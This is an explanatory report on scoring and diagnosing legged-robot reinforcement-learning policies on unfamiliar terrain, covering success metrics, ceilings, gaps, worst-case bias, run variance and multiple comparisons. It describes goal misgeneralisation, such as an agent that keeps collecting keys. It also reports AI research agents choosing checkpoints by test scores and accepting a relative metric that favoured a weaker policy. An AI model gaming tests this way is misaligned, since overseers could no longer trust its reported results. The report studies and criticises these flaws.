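An agent may keep its skills on unfamiliar levels but use them for the wrong purpose, which *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) calls *goal misgeneralisation*. This can happen when two things always go together in training but not in the test. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) gives the example of an agent that learned to collect keys for opening boxes, and kept collecting them when most were no longer useful. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) adds the condition that the agent must be able to achieve the intended goal in the test, so a walker that stands in front of a staircase it cannot climb doesn't qualify. Better skills would help that walker, but they may only make an agent with the wrong goal pursue it more effectively.

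The closest documented case to goal misgeneralisation in a legged robot involves a badly chosen reward. Cheng and colleagues wanted their robot to cross obstacles, but rewarding speed in whatever direction it faced would also have rewarded it for running around them. Running around obstacles would have earned a high reward during training too, so the problem is a flawed reward, not goal misgeneralisation. They rewarded speed towards the next waypoint instead, so a robot running at 1 m/s and 60° off course earns credit for only 0.5 m/s.

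Going around an obstacle is sometimes the correct behavior. *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End* (2022) includes a task in which the robot is supposed to avoid obstacles on its way to a target. If a robot is supposed to climb a staircase but goes around it, a researcher can test whether it learned the wrong goal by extending the staircase across the full width of the course. A robot that then climbs the staircase already had the ability. Blocking the way around with walls would be a less reliable test, because walls also change what the camera sees.

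### Diagnosing one failed staircase

Suppose a simulated four-legged robot trains on steps up to 12 cm high, then attempts a staircase with 16 cm steps 100 times. (The numbers are invented.) It succeeds four times, catches a foot on a riser 70 times, stops before the first step 18 times, and topples further up eight times.

The researcher fine-tunes a copy of the policy on the staircase, using true height maps and leaving the encoder unchanged. Both policies then make 100 attempts with the map from the robot's own sensors and 100 with the true map:

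| Policy | Successes with the sensed map | Successes with the true map |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 | 9 |
| Fine-tuned | 41 | 93 |

The 93 successes prove that the simulated body can climb the stairs. When the researcher hides the parts of the true map that the camera couldn't have seen, the fine-tuned policy still succeeds 91 times, so missing information is not an important cause of the original failures.

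The encoder misreads the stairs, but this is hard to see with the original policy, which fails even with a correct map. Supplying the true map adds only five successes for the original policy, compared with 52 for the fine-tuned policy. Correcting one part at a time would not have revealed this problem.

A replay with the true map shows that the original policy wrongly raises each foot to about 13 cm, whatever the height of the step.

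The 18 refusals could still have a separate cause. The researcher briefly retrains the original policy on its old terrain without the penalty for falling. In most attempts, the robot now walks up to the stairs and catches a foot on the first riser. It had stopped because it would probably have fallen, so the refusals are not goal misgeneralisation. The staircase has exposed two kinds of brittleness, encoder errors and a fixed foot height, and the developers need to correct both.

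### Can developers excuse any failure as impossible?

The exact physical limits of a robot's body are rarely known, so a developer could blame them for almost any failure. A single success on the same terrain with the same body rules out that explanation. Zhu and colleagues' fine-tuned specialists succeeded on nine courses that might otherwise have looked impossible.

Proving that a level is impossible takes an argument that applies to every policy, and friction sometimes provides one. For example, a robot that relies on friction needs a coefficient of at least 0.36 to walk up a long, uniform 20° slope. If the coefficient is 0.3, no policy can keep the robot from sliding back.

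If no policy has passed a level and no such argument is available, researchers can search directly for a suitable movement. Olkin and colleagues adapted recorded human movements, including ones for stairs and boxes, to the G1 by optimising them in a physics simulator. If a search like this finds a movement that works, the level is possible for the simulated body, but a failed search doesn't show that the level is impossible.

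Test reports should list separately the levels known to be possible, those known to be impossible and those still undecided. About half of the Go2's full-difficulty levels in the benchmark of Gilewicz and colleagues are undecided. Failures on those levels are not evidence that the agent is brittle, and a developer can't blame them on the robot's body either.

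## How should the scores be computed and compared?

The most useful test report gives successes and falls separately for each obstacle size, covers several training runs, and uses terrain that was not used for tuning. A single average can mislead even if every measurement is correct.

### What counts as success?

Researchers score walkers by the distance they cover, the time they stay upright, the return they earn, or how closely they follow a commanded speed. These criteria can disagree. Suppose three policies attempt a 10 m course with stairs from the 4 m mark onwards. The commanded speed is 1 m/s and time runs out after 10 seconds. (The numbers are invented.) The "stopper" walks to the stairs and stands still. The "slow" policy walks the whole time at 0.6 m/s and never falls. The "fast" policy keeps to the commanded speed but falls at the 5 m mark in half of its attempts. The return is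 30 points per metre, minus 100 for a fall, roughly as in BipedalWalker:

| Criterion | Stopper | Slow | Fast | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average time upright | 10 s | 10 s | 7.5 s | Stopper and slow |
| Average distance | 4 m | 6 m | 7.5 m | Fast |
| Average return | 120 | 180 | 175 | Slow |
| Average speed error while upright | 0.6 m/s | 0.4 m/s | 0 | Fast |
| At least 5 m without a fall | 0% | 100% | 50% | Slow |
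| Whole course without a fall | 0% | 0% | 50% | Fast |

The policy that falls half the time has a perfect speed error because speed is not measured after a fall. The last two rows use the same kind of criterion but give different results, because the required distance determines whether slow walking counts.

Real results show the same effect on a smaller scale. On the unseen terrain in *Watch Your Step*, the attention network that used the whole map covered slightly more of the commanded distance than the foothold method, but it also fell slightly more often.

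The right criterion depends on the robot's job. A delivery robot has to reach its destination, while a robot carrying an expensive sensor mainly has to stay upright. Training return is usually a poor choice, because developers set the reward weights to help the robot learn. If a paper reports falls and distance travelled separately, readers can weigh them by their own priorities.

### How high can the score go?

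In the benchmark of Gilewicz and colleagues, a robot of reference size has to finish at least 1 m from its starting point without falling, and the required distance scales with the size of the robot. The robot also receives commands to turn, and a robot that turns enough ends up close to where it began. If it walks at constant speed *v* and turns through a total angle θ (in radians) in time *T*, its final distance from the start is

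$$d = vT\,\frac{\sin(\theta/2)}{\theta/2}.$$

Under the slowest test command, a robot of reference size would travel 1.2 m in a straight line. If the command also includes a half-turn, the robot finishes only 0.76 m from the start and fails, even though it followed the command exactly. At this speed, a robot that follows its command cannot succeed if the total turn exceeds about 118°.

These turns explain the ceilings mentioned earlier, about 70% on Go1 and 95% on Barkour. Gilewicz and colleagues also give ceilings of 70% for Go2 and 62% for Spot. The terrain curriculum's 45.8% on Go1's held-out suite is therefore about 65% of what a perfect walker would score, while its 42.8% on Barkour is only 45% of the maximum. Barkour falls much further short of its ceiling than Go1 does, even though their raw scores are close.

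Spot's top commanded speed is low for its size, so the researchers gave it episodes of 15.6 seconds instead of the six seconds they gave the other robots. With six seconds, Spot's ceiling would have been lower still, because even a perfect walker on flat ground would have passed only about half of the levels.

The ceiling isn't strict, because the success test doesn't check whether the robot turned. A policy that ignored its turning commands and walked straight ahead could score above 70% on Go1. Testing with straight-line commands would remove both problems. Another option is to measure how far the robot ends up from where its commands should have taken it.

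### Why is the smallest gap a poor goal?

A policy that fails everywhere has almost no generalisation gap. On Go2, for example, PAIRED with two-way imitation solved 0.2% of the random levels and 0.1% of the held-out suite, a gap of 0.1 points. None of the fourteen methods had a gap closer to zero. The terrain curriculum had a gap of 6.4 points, but it solved 27.7% of the suite.

Kirk and colleagues see two legitimate uses for the gap. It can be used to compare policies that do equally well in training, and it can help when absolute scores on different benchmarks aren't comparable. They also point out that a method can shrink the gap just by lowering the training score. Such a method doesn't make the robot any better on new terrain, though it might still be worth combining with one that raises training performance. They recommend reporting the gap only in addition to the test score.

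The gap can easily become a project's stated goal, as it did in *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026). In that project, AI agents designed, ran and analysed experiments on a simulated Go1 robot that steers between tree-like obstacles. The task tests navigation, not walking on difficult terrain, but it raises the same scoring problem. The robot trains at 0.04 obstacles per square metre and is tested at densities from 0.01 to 0.16. In the shared instructions, the agents' goal was "the smallest gap between in-distribution and out-of-distribution performance".

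Taken literally, this goal would have favoured a robot that never reached its destination. The agents' actual score prevented that. If *S* with a subscript is the success rate at that density, the score is

$$S = \frac{S_{0.01} + S_{0.02} + S_{0.04} + 1.5\,S_{0.08} + 2\,S_{0.12} + 2.5\,S_{0.16}}{9}.$$

Two-thirds of the weight falls on densities above the one used in training, and a robot that always fails scores zero.

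One line of experiments did use a relative measure, though, dividing the success rate at unfamiliar densities by the success rate at familiar ones. A policy with a ratio of 0.82 passed the test the agents had set in advance, even though its weighted success score was 72.3, nearly 19 points below that of the project's best trained policy. A ratio has the same flaw as a gap, since a robot that succeeds in 1% of attempts at every density gets a perfect ratio of 1.

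### Can researchers leave out the impossible levels?

Gilewicz and colleagues also score each policy on only the solvable levels, meaning those that at least one of their policies passed. On Go2's full-difficulty levels, this raises ACCEL's score from 4.4% to 8.6%. The higher score is fairer only if the excluded levels are impossible, which has not been established.

The score also depends on which other policies took part. About 1,050 of Go2's 2,048 levels count as solvable. If a new policy with a camera passed 500 of the remaining levels, ACCEL's score would drop from 8.6% to about 5.8%, although ACCEL had not changed. A policy tested alone that always passed the same tenth of the levels and never passed the rest would score 100%, because only the levels it passed would count as solvable.

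Scoring only the solvable levels hardly affects how methods rank on the same robot, since it divides every score by nearly the same number. Scores from different studies are comparable only if the studies use the same list of solvable levels, so researchers should publish that list along with the score on all levels.

### How bad are the worst levels?

A policy with a good average may still fail badly on some terrain. To check for this, researchers can rank the levels by success rate and average the rates for the worst quarter. This measure is a form of *conditional value at risk*, a term from finance for the average outcome in the worst cases.

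With few attempts per level, the obvious calculation is badly biased. Suppose a policy has exactly a 50% chance of success on each of 2,000 levels and makes four attempts at each. The worst quarter should score 0.5, because all the levels are equally hard. But the number of successes per level follows a binomial distribution:

| Successes in four attempts | Share of levels | Expected number of levels |
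|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/16 | 125 |
| 1 | 4/16 | 500 |
| 2 | 6/16 | 750 |
| 3 | 4/16 | 500 |
| 4 | 1/16 | 125 |

The worst quarter contains 500 levels. It takes in all 125 levels with no successes and 375 of those with one success, so its average is

$$\frac{125 \times 0 + 375 \times 0.25}{500} = 0.1875.$$

The policy appears to have a serious weakness, but the calculation has merely collected the levels where it was unlucky.

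Gilewicz and colleagues correct this with their two rounds of four attempts. They use the first round to find the worst quarter and the second to score it, then swap the rounds and average the two results. Bad luck in the first round doesn't affect the second, so the expected score in this example is 0.5. Their simulation gave 0.49, compared with 0.19 for the naive method.

The correction matters for real policies too. On the gentler random levels, full-range randomisation on W01-TEK averages 84.5% and has a corrected worst-quarter score of 84.6%, so there is no sign of a group of especially hard levels. Without the correction, the worst quarter would have scored about 62% even if every level were equally hard. On Barkour, SFL averages 31.1% but has a corrected worst-quarter score of 19.4%, so those levels do differ in difficulty.

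Ranking and scoring levels on separate attempts still leaves some error. Suppose a quarter of the levels have a true success rate of 20% and the rest have 80%. Four attempts are too few to identify the hard levels reliably, so some easy ones end up in the "worst" quarter. The corrected score, which uses separate attempts, is about 29%, while the naive score, which reuses the ranking attempts, is about 17%. The naive score happens to be closer to the true 20% here because the upward error from misplaced easy levels partly cancels the downward error from reusing attempts. With 20 attempts per level, both methods would give almost the right answer.

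### How many training runs are enough?

Each training run starts from random network weights and uses random terrain, so the same method can produce a policy that walks well in one run and a useless one in the next. Testing each policy more times does not reduce this variation between runs. Each policy in the benchmark makes more than 14,000 attempts at the held-out suite, so the sampling error is less than half a point. Yet on Go2, ACCEL-LP's suite scores have a standard deviation of 9.8 points between runs.

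A single failed run can account for a spread like this. On flat ground, ACCEL-LP's five Go2 policies average 53% with a standard deviation of about 22 points. Four runs at 63% and one at 13% would produce those figures. Every run would then be at least 10 points from the average, and the average alone would not show that one run in five fails, which a developer would want to know.

Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) proposed better ways to summarise small numbers of runs in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*. Two of them are now common:

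- The *interquartile mean* discards the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the rest, which limits the influence of freak runs.
- A *bootstrap interval* shows how much a summary might vary. A program draws a new set of scores at random from the existing ones, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the summary. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval.

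Gilewicz and colleagues apply both to each method's 25 scores, which come from five runs on each of five robots. They first rescale each robot's scores so that the worst method's average becomes 0 and the best method's becomes 1. The bootstrap is *stratified*, meaning that every new set contains five scores from each robot.

The interquartile mean can also discard important results. PAIRED with two-way imitation has the best suite result on Spot, but its interquartile mean for the suite is only 0.28, the lowest of all the methods. Its five Spot scores are almost certainly its highest, so the calculation excludes them. It would also exclude a method's one disastrous run in five, which may matter most for safety.

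Rescaling can also exaggerate small differences between methods. On the gentler random levels, the methods' averages span 3.8 points on Spot and 39.4 on Go1. Stretching both ranges to the same scale makes one point on Spot count as much as ten on Go1, even though Spot's small differences may be mostly noise. Which method comes first then depends on the summary used. On these levels, ACCEL and the terrain curriculum tie for first by average rank over the five robots, while ACCEL-LP has the highest interquartile mean.

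With only three runs, these tools offer little protection. Zhang and colleagues note that the interquartile mean of three scores is the median, so they report the ordinary mean with a bootstrap interval. But one in 27 bootstrap resamples (3.7%) consists of the lowest score three times, and the same share consists of the highest. A 95% interval cuts off only 2.5% at each end, so it runs from the lowest score to the highest. If each run is equally likely to land above or below the method's typical score, all three land on the same side a quarter of the time, and the nominal 95% interval then misses the typical score.

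Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their intervals are too narrow. They ran the whole project twice, once with a program that advised the agents according to a researcher's preferences and once without it. By the project's usual rule, five lines of research beat their baselines with the adviser and four without. With Student's *t* intervals, which allow for small samples, the counts fell to two with the adviser and three without, so the statistical rule determined which version appeared to do better.

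### How many comparisons did the researchers make?

At a significance threshold of 5%, one in 20 comparisons between equally good methods gives a false alarm on average. Gilewicz and colleagues compare the leading method with the 13 others for each robot and set of test levels, which makes 260 comparisons across five robots and four sets of levels. If all the methods were equally good, at least 13 of these comparisons would give a false alarm on average, and probably more, because a method that leads by chance has had an unusually good result.

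The researchers say they did not correct for multiple comparisons. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance threshold by the number of comparisons. The threshold becomes about 0.004 for 13 comparisons and about 0.0005 for all 91 possible pairs of methods on one robot. PLR's lead over full-range randomisation on Go1's random levels has a p-value of 0.002, so it passes the first threshold but not the second. Which threshold applies depends on whether the researchers chose that pair before or after they saw the results.

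The correction also makes real differences harder to detect, so a method that is not excluded may still be worse than the leader. Reporting the size of each difference with an interval, and testing only a few comparisons chosen in advance, is usually more helpful.

### What happens if developers tune on the test terrain?

A test is no longer independent once its results influence the policy. Suppose a developer tries five settings, each with a true success rate of 90%, and measures each with a standard error of one percentage point. The highest of the five scores will be about 91.2% on average. The extra 1.2 points are luck and would disappear in a new test.

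Zhang and colleagues found a larger effect in one experiment, where the agents saved several versions of a policy during training and kept the one that scored best at the test densities. It beat the baseline by 4.95 points, but an audit attributed about 1.9 of those points to the selection. The project's highest score, 92.4, has a similar weakness because the agents used the test densities to pick the best of five settings for the policy's added collision filter. The researchers flag this choice and warn that their interval does not account for it.

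Tuning can leak information about the test levels even if none of them appear in training. A developer who keeps adjusting the rewards until the robot climbs the test staircase has fitted the policy to that staircase.

Developers usually keep two sets of unfamiliar terrain, one for choosing settings and one for a single final test. The two sets should contain different types of terrain, not just terrain generated from different seeds. If both contain the same type of staircase, the final result is little evidence of how the agent would perform on other structures.

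### Why is a curve better than an average?

Two policies with the same average can suit very different buildings. In this invented example, each policy attempts staircases with six different step heights:

| Step height | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 cm | 100% | 85% |
| 12 cm | 100% | 75% |
| 14 cm | 95% | 65% |
| 16 cm | 50% | 50% |
| 18 cm | 5% | 40% |
| 20 cm | 0% | 35% |
| Average | 58.3% | 58.3% |

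Both policies also have a capability envelope of 16 cm, the largest step they pass half the time. But policy A is nearly reliable on 14 cm steps and useless on 20 cm ones, while policy B isn't reliable on any staircase but sometimes climbs the highest. Adding more low staircases to the test would put A ahead, and adding more high ones would favour B, so the average depends partly on which step heights the designer chose.

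A curve of success against step height avoids this problem, especially if it marks the training limit. Readers can then see whether performance drops at the limit or was already declining before it. Zhang and colleagues plot success against obstacle density in this way. They first varied the shape and size of the obstacles and the size of the room, but success fell by less than ten points. They focused on density because it lowered success by tens of points.

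Terrain with several features has no single size to plot, but researchers can compare two methods level by level. Gilewicz and colleagues pool 40 attempts per level for each method and count the levels on which each does better. This distinguishes a method that is slightly better everywhere from one that is better on some terrain and worse on the rest. Chance alone would make two identical policies with a true success rate of 50% differ by about nine percentage points on a typical level. The researchers therefore compare the observed difference with the one they would expect from identical policies.

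### What should a report state?

A report on an out-of-distribution terrain test should include:

- the success criterion, with the required distance and time limit, and the rate of falls as a separate figure
- the highest score a perfect walker could get, and the policy's own score on flat ground
- the training limits, and which test levels lie outside them
- the training and test scores themselves, alongside any gap or ratio
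- success at each size of obstacle
- the number of training runs, the score of each run, and the number of attempts per level
- the policies that defined the "solvable" levels, and the attempts that identified the "worst" ones
- the number of methods and settings the researchers compared, and any correction for it
- the terrain on which the developers chose settings and saved versions of the policy.
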